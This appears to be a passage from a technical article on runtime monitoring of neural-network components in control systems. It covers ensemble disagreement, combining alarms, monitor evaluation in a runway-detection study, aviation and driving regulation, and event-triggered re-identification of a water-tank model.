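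The override rule is risky, however, because a single overoptimistic model can keep the ordinary controller in charge while the other four predict danger. Calibration reduces this risk only for states like those in the calibration set. Overriding as soon as one model predicts danger would be more cautious but not necessarily safer. The worst filter probably did badly because it took over too early, in situations that were rare in its safety policy's training data.

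The complete system is also tested by running the final controller from many new starting states and counting the violations. This test doesn't rely on the calibration of the individual models, but its guarantee holds only if the starting states come from the same distribution and the dynamics are unchanged.

### Computing cost and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of K models requires K training runs, K sets of stored weights and K evaluations per prediction. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* notes that running the members in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce total computation. The tank's five small networks can easily handle one prediction every 10 s, but five large vision models may be too much for a drone's onboard computer.

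Snapshot ensembles need only one training run, but they still need K evaluations. Kurniawan and colleagues found that, on familiar data, snapshot ensembles performed much like ensembles whose members started from different weights.

Monte Carlo dropout also trains just one network. Dropout switches off random nodes during training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so during operation. Evaluating the same input several times therefore gives different answers, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. On familiar carbon structures, this spread matched the typical error better than the bootstrap ensemble's did. But it also depends on the share of nodes switched off, which the designer chooses, and it was no more reliable on unfamiliar structures.

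Other kinds of random variation may be unrelated to a model's uncertainty. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a robot policy that turns images and instructions into actions. The software added random noise to produce several candidate actions and measured how much they differed. Across 50 test settings, the median rank correlation between this spread and safety violations was −0.007. The spread had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise, so it mostly measured the noise. Before replacing an ensemble with a method that needs less computation, engineers should check that the method's spread rises on inputs where the model is known to fail.

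## Combining the indicators and measuring the result

Each indicator responds to only some changes, so the combination of alarms can help identify the cause. The table shows when each monitor on the tank would first raise an alarm. The residual monitor combines a CUSUM (h = 8) with a 15 mm limit on single errors. Coverage checks use the same prediction errors, so they have no separate column. The last two rows show a leak into the tank and a harmless step in inflow from 0.0185 to 0.0215.

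| What happens | Input statistics | Residuals | Water balance | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow rise | First reading | After several minutes | No alarm | About 110 s |
| Partial clog | No alarm | About 2.7 min | No alarm | No alarm |
| Meter drift | No alarm | No alarm | Usually 10 s | No alarm |
| Closed outlet | 10 s | 10 s | No alarm | 20 s |
| Unmetered inflow of 0.0005 | No alarm | About 2.7 min | 10 to 20 s | No alarm |
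| Ordinary step in inflow | First reading | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

### From pattern to cause

An alarm from the residuals alone suggests that the outlet has changed, and one from the water balance alone suggests a faulty outflow meter. If the input and disagreement indicators both raise alarms, the tank has reached levels the networks never trained on. The residuals also raise an alarm in this case, but only when the level nears 1.4 m, where the networks' mean prediction of the outflow is about 2% too low and the measured level is therefore below the predicted one. After a clog, the measured level is above the predicted one, so the sign of the residual distinguishes the two cases.

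Some causes, such as the leak and an inflow meter that reads 2.5% too low, produce identical patterns. Operators could tell these two apart by shutting off the inflow for two or three samples. The leak would still add 5 litres per sample, but a meter with a percentage error would correctly read zero.

A sensor fault can also produce the same readings as the clog. Suppose the level sensor slowly drifts until it reads 5 cm too high. The true level is 1.00 m, the reading is 1.05 m, and both flow meters read 0.0200. These readings match those after the clog, so every indicator gives the same result. A second level sensor would distinguish the two faults. Without one, engineers would have to compare residuals at different levels. The clog's effect grows with the level, whereas the sensor fault's effect shrinks from 5.5 mm at 0.8 m to 4.5 mm at 1.2 m. The distinction matters because refitting the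 model would be right for the clog but would hide the sensor fault.

When the readings can't distinguish between two causes, maintenance records can show which is more likely. If clogs have been five times as common as drifting level sensors, and both produce this pattern equally reliably, the odds are five to one for a clog. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes an onboard monitor that can do this kind of Bayesian reasoning, although the test on a taxiing aircraft did not use that feature.

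Two simultaneous faults can also look like a single different fault. For example, a clog and a drifting outflow meter together raise both the residuals and the balance, much as a leak does.

### Any alarm, or a vote

The simplest rule is to act on any alarm. If each of four monitors gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the system gives at most four per 1,000 hours, or one every 250 hours, however the monitors depend on one another. The total is lower if some false alarms coincide. To keep the system to at most one per 1,000 hours, engineers can allow each monitor one per 4,000 hours. For the CUSUM, that means raising h by about 1.4, which delays detection of the clog by about 28 s.

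This calculation covers only random false alarms. If operators make three ordinary step changes in inflow a day, the input monitor adds three alarms a day. Raising its threshold enough to ignore these steps would also make it miss real faults. A better remedy is to give the monitor the commanded steps as an input, or to respond to its alarms with something milder than switching to the fallback controller.

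A vote reduces false alarms by requiring, for example, two of the four monitors to agree. If the monitors were independent and each false alarm lasted one minute, two false alarms would overlap only about once in 5 million hours. But all four monitors on the tank use the level sensor. One wrong reading of 1.3 m would exceed the input limit, produce a residual of 300 mm, leave 300 litres unexplained in the balance and push the ensemble past its threshold. If such a glitch occurs once in 10,000 hours, the vote produces false alarms 500 times as often as it would with independent monitors.

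The vote also misses real faults. The clog triggers only the residuals and the meter drift triggers only the balance, so a two-of-four vote would never detect either. It would detect the inflow rise only after a 110 s wait for the ensemble. Voting suits redundant measurements, such as those from three level sensors, that should all react to the same fault, but not indicators chosen because they react to different faults.

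Shared weaknesses also affect the choice of monitors. One design principle in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) is that a monitor should not fail in the same way as the component it watches. For the tank, this is a reason to give the overflow alarm its own float switch.

### Checks in series and learned combinations

In a series, each monitor receives only the inputs that the previous one accepted. If any monitor can reject an input, the outcome is the same as under the any-alarm rule. The order affects only how much computation the system does and which monitor is recorded as rejecting an input. Designers usually put input checks first so that the network doesn't have to process the inputs they reject.

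A series can also require a second check to confirm the first alarm. On the tank, a 10 mm limit on single residuals gives a false alarm every 22 samples. If a second check wrongly confirms one in 100 of these, the rate falls to one in 2,200 samples. However, the series misses more real faults than a single check. If each check independently detects 95% of real faults, only 90% are detected by both.

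Persistence rules are a common form of confirmation. For the taxiing aircraft, He and colleagues use a rule that raises an alarm when the heading error exceeds 10° and does not return to 8° or less within about ten seconds. The rule ignores the neural network's brief errors, which the steering controller can correct.

Engineers can also combine indicators into a score. If the weights are fixed, a low indicator can mask a high one. In the trust score for airflow predictions, for example, maximum uncertainty with an equation residual of zero gives 0.6, which counts as yellow, so uncertainty alone cannot turn a region red.

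A classifier can learn the weights from examples of normal and faulty operation, and can pick up useful combinations, such as a large residual with an intact water balance. But serious faults are rare, so most of the examples have to come from simulation, and the weights will reflect the mix of cases simulated. A classifier trained mostly on inflow rises would put most of its weight on input statistics and could ignore the residuals that reveal a clog. A safer design therefore keeps a separate alarm for each indicator and adds one based on the learned score.

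### Combining the strength of evidence

Alarm rules discard the strength of each signal. Suppose all four monitors report a p-value of 0.1, which is unremarkable on its own. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values and compares the product with what four independent monitors would produce by chance. The combined p-value is 0.018, which is fairly strong evidence of a change.

However, if all four p-values come from the same level reading, they are nearly one number counted four times, and the evidence is no stronger than a single p-value of 0.1. If the four p-values were identical, a Fisher test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% would raise a false alarm in about 8% of samples.

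The betting wealth of a test martingale is easier to combine. If four monitors each start with a wealth of 1 and their bets are fair, their average wealth has an expected value of 1 even if their results are closely related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. If one monitor reaches 400 and the other three are at zero, the average is 100, which is high enough to raise an alarm with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. For this guarantee to hold over an unlimited run, each monitor's bets must be fair even given the other monitors' past readings.

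Averaging the four wealths delays detection somewhat. After the clog, only the residual martingale grows, and it has to reach nearly 400 instead of 100, which takes about 30 samples instead of 23. Multiplying the wealths would be faster if all of them grew, but it is valid only under stronger conditions, such as independence. It would also be useless here, because one bettor with nothing left would reduce the product to zero.

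### Measuring what a monitor achieves

Engineers often test a monitor by checking whether it recognizes altered inputs. Kaakai and Raffi describe such a test for a system that inspects welds at a Renault plant. The monitor flags photographs that are too dark, too bright or too blurred. LNE, a French testing organization, tested it on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of alteration, the monitor flagged 90% to 100% of the images with medium or strong alterations, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were correct.

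These figures don't measure whether the classifier misjudged any welds. An alarm counted as correct if the image was noticeably altered, even if the classifier still got the weld right. The share of correct alarms also depends on how many test images were altered. That share was 79% for dark images. If half the test images were dark, the monitor must have flagged about 26% of the others. At that rate, fewer than 4% of the monitor's alarms would be correct in a factory where one image in 100 is dark.

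Dario and colleagues use three measures that count the model's errors instead, each as a share of all inputs:

- Safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the output.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the output.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. A monitor that rejects everything has no residual hazard, but its availability cost equals the model's accuracy, so neither residual hazard nor availability cost means much without the other.

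A single total can still hide weaknesses. Ferreira and colleagues note that a monitor may catch errors from one threat but miss those from another. They recommend testing it on every threat that the safety analysis identifies. For the tank, that means separate figures for each row of the disturbance table.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or marked one in the wrong place. To count as correct, a predicted box had to overlap the true box by at least 70% of their combined area, rather than the usual 50%.

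Three monitors worked in series:

1. The design-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4° to either side of the approach path.
2. The input monitor checked the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of the image against the training data.
3. The internal monitor checked values from the layer just before the network's output. It compared them with boxes drawn around the values from correct detections in training.

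| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Design domain and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| Design domain and internal | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Input and internal | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

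The three monitors together cut undetected errors by almost half, from 20.2% to 10.5% of images. They caught 48% of the errors, close to the 51% that three independent monitors with the same individual results would catch. This supports Dario and colleagues' conclusion that the monitors complement one another.

But the monitors also rejected images that the network got right, and these rejections made up 31.1% of all images. In total, the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced undetected errors to 12.0%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, which is not much lower than its error rate without monitors.

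The internal monitor was the most selective. The network was wrong on 38% of the images it rejected, compared with 22% for the design-domain monitor and 21% for the input monitor. Since the network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, the other two monitors did little better than chance at finding errors. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the design-domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the specification. Rejecting an image from outside the approved approach path can be correct even if the network finds the runway.

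Whether the rejections are worthwhile depends on how much worse an undetected error is than an unnecessary rejection. The internal monitor alone is worthwhile if an undetected error is at least 1.7 times as bad, since 6.6/4.0 is about 1.7. Adding the other two prevents errors on another 5.7% of images but lowers availability by a further 24.5%, so they are worthwhile only if the ratio is above 4.3. The ratio could be far higher for a landing aircraft, provided that the pilot or another system can take over so often. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for deployment.

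These measures also treat each image separately, whereas an aircraft captures many images during one approach. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a well-designed system can survive a single wrong output and that a persistent error is more dangerous. A monitor that assessed several images together might therefore reject fewer of them without adding much risk, but this experiment did not test that.

### Corrupted images

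In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They left out the design-domain monitor because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude had not changed. The written design domain excludes fog, but the monitor had no weather data, so it could not check for it. The table gives some of the results.

| Corruption and level | Errors | Input monitor: gain / cost | Internal monitor: gain / cost |
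|---|---|---|---|
| Slight brightness change | 28.1% | 23.8% / 57.2% | 6.6% / 8.5% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% / 57.9% | 9.4% / 11.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

The input monitor usually caught far more errors than the internal one, but often because it rejected nearly everything. It rejected at least 99.8% of the images in six of the 15 settings. This was sensible with severe noise, because the network was wrong on most of the images. But with slight noise, the network was right on about two thirds of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too.

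Frosted blur was the exception. At the medium level, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and each monitor caught errors on only about 6% of all images. Using both monitors raised this to 11.2%, which left undetected errors on 27.5% of images.

The internal monitor was the most selective on ordinary images but caught only 4.7% out of 81.6% with severe noise. Testing only on ordinary images would have hidden this weakness. The input monitor would have looked almost perfect if it had been tested only on corrupted images.

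### Why good ranking does not make a usable alarm

Studies often report how well a monitor ranks risky cases above safe ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen risky case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing monitors, but it gives little indication of how often an alarm would go off.

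In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) study OpenVLA, a neural network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In simulation, OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 episodes with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values to recognize the steps shortly before a failure.

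Within failed episodes, the classifier identified the last 15 steps before the recorded failure with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method, which measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image moved slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496. But when the threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with normal images, the classifier gave 3.32 warnings per episode in those runs.

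The threshold explains much of this. Each warning lasted three steps and warnings were active 2.63% of the time, so an average episode had about 380 steps. About 5% of those steps, or 19, exceed a 95th-percentile threshold by definition. Mahato and Ren required two consecutive steps above the threshold and added a pause after each warning, which reduced the number of warnings but left more than three per episode.

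A higher threshold would give fewer warnings but miss more failures. Suppose the scores were Gaussian with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.972. At the 95th percentile, the classifier would flag about 86% of the steps shortly before a failure. To give only one false warning in ten normal episodes, it could flag at most one normal step in 3,800, and would then flag about 22% of the steps shortly before a failure. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept.

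Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the robot also failed in 43 of the 100 episodes with normal images. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold and counted the warnings on the same runs, so new runs could produce more warnings. The high AUROC may also be inflated, because the training and test episodes started from the same arrangements of objects. When the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

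Engineers need to measure a continuously running monitor's false alarms per hour, the share of failures it detects at that false-alarm rate, and the time left to respond. They need to do this on episodes that were not used to train the monitor or set its threshold.

### What regulators ask for

Formal aviation rules for learned components are still in preparation. EASA describes its machine learning guidance as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but manufacturers can use it until the formal rules are available. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) reports that certification guidance calls for mandatory supervision of environmental conditions during operation and a check that operating conditions match the training distribution.

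These two requirements correspond to the design-domain and input monitors in the runway experiment. Meeting only these requirements would leave many errors undetected, because neither monitor checks for signs that the network itself has failed.

EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

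In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives participating countries six months to object, so the regulation was still pending in early December. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

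The other text is a global technical regulation. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that manufacturers must describe the operational design domain, including geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. The driving system must also detect and respond to objects and events that matter for driving. A monitor can check whether the vehicle is near the edge of the design domain only if the description is specific enough to measure. "Heavy rain", for example, would need a limit in millimetres per hour or a test of camera visibility.

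According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting than on fixed tests with pass marks. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In-service monitoring covers more than the indicators on one vehicle. A draft guidance document summarized by GlobalAutoRegs includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. Such reports can reveal a problem across a fleet, but too late to help the vehicle that had it.

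Without fixed pass marks, the manufacturer bears much of the burden of justifying a monitor's thresholds. False alarms, misses and detection delays for each foreseeable fault are natural evidence for the safety case. Hodge and colleagues add that developers should decide before deployment how to respond immediately to each alert, how to assess the impact, and how to correct the underlying problem.

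## Re-identification: deciding when and how to refit the model

If the alarms point to changed dynamics, engineers can estimate the plant model again from recent data, a process called re-identification. Routine data are often unsuitable for refitting the model at every step without alarms, which is roughly how the self-repairing ensemble works.

### Problems with continuous refitting

Suppose a controller holds the tank's level close to 1.00 m while software keeps fitting the formula

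outflow = c × √level + d

to the last 100 samples. At 1.00 m the outflow is simply c + d. The data determine this sum well, but they contain little information about c alone, because the level varies by only about 5 mm. The standard error of c is about 0.02, as large as its true value. The estimate therefore wanders from window to window, and d moves the other way to compensate. Predictions at 1.00 m stay accurate, so the residuals look normal. But if c is 0.02 too high when the level moves to 1.20 m, each prediction there is off by 19 mm, almost four times the normal noise.

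These data lack excitation, the variation in the inputs that makes a model's parameters recoverable. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard definition for linear plants. The input sequence forms the first row of a matrix, and each later row is the row above shifted by one sample, up to L rows. The input is persistently exciting of order L if no row is a weighted sum of the others. A constant inflow fails for any L above 1, because all the rows are the same. A linear model with one state, such as a linearized tank, needs order 2. The condition ignores noise, so tiny random variations in the input can satisfy it and still leave a standard error of 100%. Engineers therefore have to check the standard errors too.

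Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control*, warn that permanent learning can diverge when a plant is standing still. Mallick and colleagues add that a model that learns continuously can forget conditions that have not occurred recently.

Continuous refitting also fits the model to temporary disturbances. If rain adds 0.0005 cubic metres per second to the tank for an hour, the fitted outflow falls by the same amount. When the rain stops, the predictions are wrong by 5 mm in the other direction until the model adapts again.

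A refit can hide a fault in the same way. In a simulated district heating system, Mallick and colleagues made the supply water 1 °C colder than the controller requested. Their software detected the loss of performance and retuned the controller, and performance was acceptable again by the eighth day, although the offset remained. This is a good outcome if unavoidable heat loss causes the offset, but not if a failing valve does.

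### A loop with three states

*Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization*, by Igor Ladnik, describes a supervisory loop that refits only after several checks. The controller first identifies the model's parameters, then plans a trajectory and follows it. While it follows the plan, the supervisor is in one of three states:

- **Normal.** At every step, the software checks only the one-step prediction error.
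- **Suspect.** If the errors stay outside their limits, the software collects more data and runs its second stage of tests, on matters such as persistence and excitation.
- **Re-identify.** If the evidence supports a change in the parameters, the software fits them again and makes a new plan. A safe policy controls the plant in the meantime.

A temporary disturbance or an actuator at its limit can make the system depart from its planned trajectory even when the model is right, so a departure alone does not justify a refit.

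The supervisor uses one threshold for entering the suspicious state and a lower one for returning to normal. Suppose the tank's supervisor monitors the mean of the last 20 residuals, which has a standard deviation of 1.1 mm. With a single threshold of 4 mm and a true bias of 4 mm, the mean would keep crossing the threshold in both directions. If the supervisor instead returns to normal only when the mean falls below 2 mm, it will usually stay in the suspicious state until it has enough data to decide.

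The refit has to use only recent data or give them more weight than older data. If it weighted every sample equally and included a full day of samples from before the tank's clog and 100 from after it, the estimated outflow would fall by 0.03% instead of 2.5%.

Ladnik accepts a new model only after checking its predictions on data that was not used directly in the fit. The software also checks that the inputs varied enough, that the estimates are stable, and that no estimate has reached its permitted limit. The software then plans from the state the plant will be in when the plan is ready, since the plant keeps moving during the calculation.

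Three simulations demonstrate the identification. For an oscillator with a true parameter of 1.4 and an initial guess of 1, the estimate was 1.4026. The estimates of a quadcopter's mass and moments of inertia were within about 0.4% of the true values, and those of a lunar lander's thruster efficiencies were within 0.1%. But each simulation identifies the parameters once, at the start, and they don't change afterward. The simulations don't test whether the supervisor detects a change, how often it refits unnecessarily, or whether it recovers.

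### A trigger with a guarantee

Ladnik leaves the choice of thresholds to the designer. Schlüter and colleagues calculate them from the model, for linear plants with Gaussian noise. Their method, event-triggered learning, watches the control cost, which penalizes both deviations from the target and control effort. The controller is a linear quadratic regulator, which minimizes the long-run average of this cost. Over the last N steps the cost is

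J = Σ xᵀQx,

where x is the plant's state and Q holds the penalties. (The control input is proportional to the state, so Q can include control effort.)

If the model is right, the N states are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance Σ that follows from the model. The distribution of J then has the moment generating function

M(ξ) = E[e^(ξJ)] = 1 / √det(I − 2ξΩΣ),

where Ω is a block-diagonal matrix with N copies of Q. The Chernoff bound states that, for any positive ξ at which M is finite, the probability of J reaching κ is at most M(ξ)e^(−ξκ). Setting this bound to η/2 and choosing the ξ that gives the lowest threshold yields

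κ⁺ = min over ξ > 0 of [ln M(ξ) − ln(η/2)] / ξ.

Negative values of ξ give a lower threshold κ⁻ in the same way. A refit starts when J leaves the interval between the two thresholds. If the model is right, the chance of J leaving the interval at any given step is at most η.

The Chernoff bound is somewhat cautious, as a rough comparison on the tank shows. If each of 20 residuals is divided by its standard deviation and squared, and the results are summed, the Chernoff thresholds for η = 1% are 5.8 and 48, while the exact ones are 7.4 and 40. The bound also works for correlated states, because Σ includes the correlation between one step and the next.

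A simpler trigger uses Hoeffding's inequality to compare the average cost with its expected value. The inequality requires independent samples with a known maximum, but successive control costs are not independent and have no known maximum. Schlüter and colleagues therefore assumed a limit on the state and left 60-step gaps between 60-step cost windows. With 20 windows, the trigger needed about 2,400 steps of data and used only half of them. A guarantee of η = 1% would have required the average to move by 36% of the largest cost that the assumed limit allows, which is far above ordinary costs. The trigger detected no changes until they relaxed η to 25%, which lowers the requirement to 23%.

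In a simulation with four changes to the plant, the mean-based trigger took 2,480, 435 and 1,838 steps to detect three of them and missed the other. The Chernoff trigger, with η = 1% and a window of 200 steps, detected all four within 50 to 280 steps. In a larger test with almost 400,000 changes, the Chernoff trigger was slower and less predictable when the change was small.

The guarantee applies to each step, not to a whole run. In the larger test, false triggers occurred at fewer than 0.01% of steps, well below the guaranteed maximum of 1%. But for a controller running at 500 steps per second, a rate of 0.01% would mean one false trigger every 20 seconds on average. In their hardware experiment, Schlüter and colleagues also required the cost to stay outside its limits for more than 10 seconds, so that a brief disturbance, such as a jolt to the equipment, would not start a refit.

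That experiment used a motor-driven arm that balances a pendulum upright. The controller started with a slightly wrong model, and the trigger responded after 17.8 seconds. The software then added a test signal to the motor command, fitted a new model, and calculated a new controller and new thresholds. The control cost fell to roughly half its earlier average. After about six minutes the team attached a weight to the pendulum, and the trigger detected that change too. These results come from one illustrative run. The trigger was switched off during the learning experiment.

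Monitoring the cost avoids refits that would bring no benefit, but it has drawbacks for safety. Stronger disturbances also raise the cost, even if the dynamics are unchanged. Some model errors barely affect the cost. After a clog, for example, the model is wrong, but a controller with integral action can still hold the tank's level at its target.

### Newer triggers

Schoellig and colleagues now list event-triggered learning among the ways to avoid updating a model at every step. Recent versions differ mainly in what they monitor. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) bases the decision to update on a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that should shrink over time, and accounts for the time an update takes to compute.

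*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) analyzes a controller that tries to cancel everything predictable in the plant's next output. If it succeeds, only noise remains, so the average squared output equals the noise variance σ². A monitor raises an alarm when this average reaches σ² + Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest increase it must detect. The controller then applies random inputs, fits a new model and clears the monitor's stored values. The paper proves that, with a chosen probability, there are no false alarms in the whole run and the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

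The proof requires a known noise variance, enough time between changes, and changes that raise the output power under the old controller. Its constants are also very conservative. For noise that never exceeds three standard deviations, a change that doubles the output power, and a run of a million steps with a 5% risk of failure, the formula requires at least 1.36 million recorded outputs, which is more than the whole run contains. The result describes how the delay grows, but engineers would have to choose a practical window by testing.

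Other designs limit the disruption from each alarm. Mallick and colleagues first adjust the controller's cost function and constraints, and refit the model only if performance stays poor. In the heating system, these adjustments were enough for the 1 °C offset and for a moderate shift in demand, but a larger shift required a new model. *Self-Identifying Internal Model-Based Online Optimization* (2025) restarts identification when its error worsens significantly, and keeps the previous controller if it cannot compute a new one.

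*AURORA* (2025) also enforces a minimum time between controller changes, because rapid switching can make a system unstable even when every controller is stable on its own. In one test, a 20% change in mass at 15 s led to a refit at 26 s, and performance recovered by about 40 s.

### Test signals and their cost

If routine operation provides too little excitation, engineers can add a test signal. In continuous plants this is usually a step test, a series of small jumps in the inputs. According to Kono and Koizumi, operators have to watch the plant throughout the test, the signals can push it past its operating limits, and designing safe ones often means paying the control system's vendor. Signals should therefore be as small and short as the required accuracy allows. Schoellig and colleagues describe dual control, which builds this trade-off into the controller's objective by adding an information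 term to the usual performance term, so that the controller probes the plant when the expected knowledge is worth the disturbance.

Planning a safe test requires a model, but the model may be wrong by this point. On the clean tank, alternating the inflow between 0.018 and 0.022 moves the level between 0.81 and 1.21 m. With a 10% clog, the same test would raise the level to 1.49 m, less than a centimetre below the rim, where ordinary fluctuations would make the tank overflow. The test therefore needs a stopping rule that does not depend on the model, such as a level limit of 1.25 m.

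Without a test signal, feedback can bias the estimates. Suppose the tank's controller reduces the inflow by 0.0002 for every centimetre that the level is too high. Unmeasured rain adds 0.0003, and the level settles 1 cm higher, with the metered inflow 0.0002 lower. Reducing the inflow by 0.0002 actually lowers the level by 2 cm, but an engineer who compared settled levels with metered inflows would conclude that it raises the level by 1 cm. More data of this kind would not help, because every shower produces the same wrong ratio, which depends only on the controller. A change of setpoint or a test signal moves the inflow for reasons unrelated to the rain, so the engineer can use it to estimate the true effect.

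Fitting one-step changes in level avoids this bias if the prediction errors are independent, because the controller sets the inflow before the next error occurs. Rain that lasts for hours makes the errors dependent. Engineers could correct for the feedback if they knew exactly how the controller works, but Kono and Koizumi note that vendors often keep their algorithms secret.

Their own method uses routine data from around setpoint changes. It adjusts the old model's coefficients to fit these data, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute adjustments, which leaves most coefficients unchanged. To choose the penalty's strength, they fit the model around one setpoint change, test it around another, and swap the two.

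One test halved two of the gains (the output change per unit of input) in a simulated distillation column, and the method recovered both to within 2%. The transport delay also rose from 3 to 7 minutes, which the method estimated as 7.6. Without the penalty, the refitted model showed false oscillations. Even with it, the method introduced a small error into a part of the model that had been correct. The model can be updated only as often as the setpoint changes, so the method suits slow ageing but not sudden faults.

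### Refitting the clogged outlet

On the tank, the CUSUM with h = 8 raises an alarm about 16 samples after the partial clog. The supervisor then collects 100 more samples. For each one, it calculates the implied outflow as the metered inflow minus the rate at which water accumulates in the tank. On average, the implied outflow is 0.975 times what the networks predict, with a standard error of 0.0025.

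The simplest refit multiplies the networks' predictions by this factor. Retraining all their weights would be riskier, because 100 samples near 1.05 m contain almost no information about the outflow at 0.8 m. Using a single factor keeps the shape of the curve that the networks learned from the full range of levels, but it assumes that the clog reduces outflow by the same percentage at every level.

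The supervisor then tests the corrected model on the next 100 samples. The mean squared error falls from about 50 to 25 square millimetres, the normal noise level. The mean residual should be close to zero. Its standard error is 0.7 mm, including the uncertainty in the factor, so a reasonable rule is to accept the model if the mean is within 1.4 mm of zero. This check happens about 36 minutes after the clog.

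Passing this test shows that the predictions are good near 1.05 m, but not that the supervisor has found the cause. *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors* (2026) similarly warns that better tracking in one of its simulations did not mean that the model's coefficients had reached their true values. Only one of the plant's coefficients had changed, but all three in the model were free to adapt.

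### A drifting meter learned as a clog

Now suppose the outlet is clean but the inflow meter reads 2.5% too low. The true inflow is 0.0205 and the meter shows 0.0200. At 1.00 m the level rises by 5 mm per sample, so the implied outflow is 0.0195 and the fitted factor is again 0.975. The next 100 samples fit this factor too, because the meter is still wrong. Even a test at another level would not help, since a percentage error in the inflow and one in the outflow lead to the same settled levels.

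After the refit, the residuals return to normal and the alarm stops. The meter may keep drifting, and further refits may keep hiding the drift. Suppose the meter eventually reads 20% too low while a controller holds the level at 1.00 m. The true inflow is 0.020, but the meter shows 0.016. If the outlet then closes, the model predicts an overflow after 31 s, but the tank overflows after 25 s.

In *Event-triggered Pulse Control with Model Learning (if Necessary)*, Baumann, Solowjow and colleagues (2019) explain that output data alone cannot separate a constant sensor bias from a constant disturbance, because both add a constant term to a linear model. Either can be estimated if the other is absent.

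Telling a faulty inflow meter from a clog requires another measurement. On the tank, the outflow meter provides it, because the water balance alarm responds to a faulty inflow meter but not to a clog. The supervisor should therefore not refit the model while that alarm is active. It should also limit the total correction since the original model, not just the correction in each refit. With a 5% limit, for example, a steadily drifting meter would trigger an inspection of the tank at the second or third refit. A factor above 1 should also trigger an inspection, because a clog can't make the outlet carry more water than it did when clean.

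### Changed parameters or a wrong model

A refit can succeed only if some choice of parameters describes the changed plant. Suppose a crack opens in the tank wall at 1.1 m and leaks 0.0005 cubic metres per second whenever the water is above it. The best factor is 1.00 at 1.0 m and about 1.02 at 1.2 m. A model refitted at either level passes a test at that level but fails once the water crosses the crack. No single factor is right both above and below the crack, because the leak has changed the shape of the relation between level and outflow.

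Ladnik lists several signs of such structural inadequacy:

- Errors remain large after a refit, or shrink only on the data used for fitting.
- The residuals depend on the state, the input or the operating regime.
- The estimates change a lot when the data window moves slightly.
- The estimates repeatedly end up at their permitted limits.

None of these is conclusive over a short period, since an unmeasured outside force can produce the same signs.

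In the pendulum experiment, tilting the base by a degree or more was easy to detect, but the tilted pendulum needed a constant push to stay upright, and the linear model had no term for that push. Schlüter and colleagues found it difficult to identify new thresholds and concluded that their approach would need adjusting.

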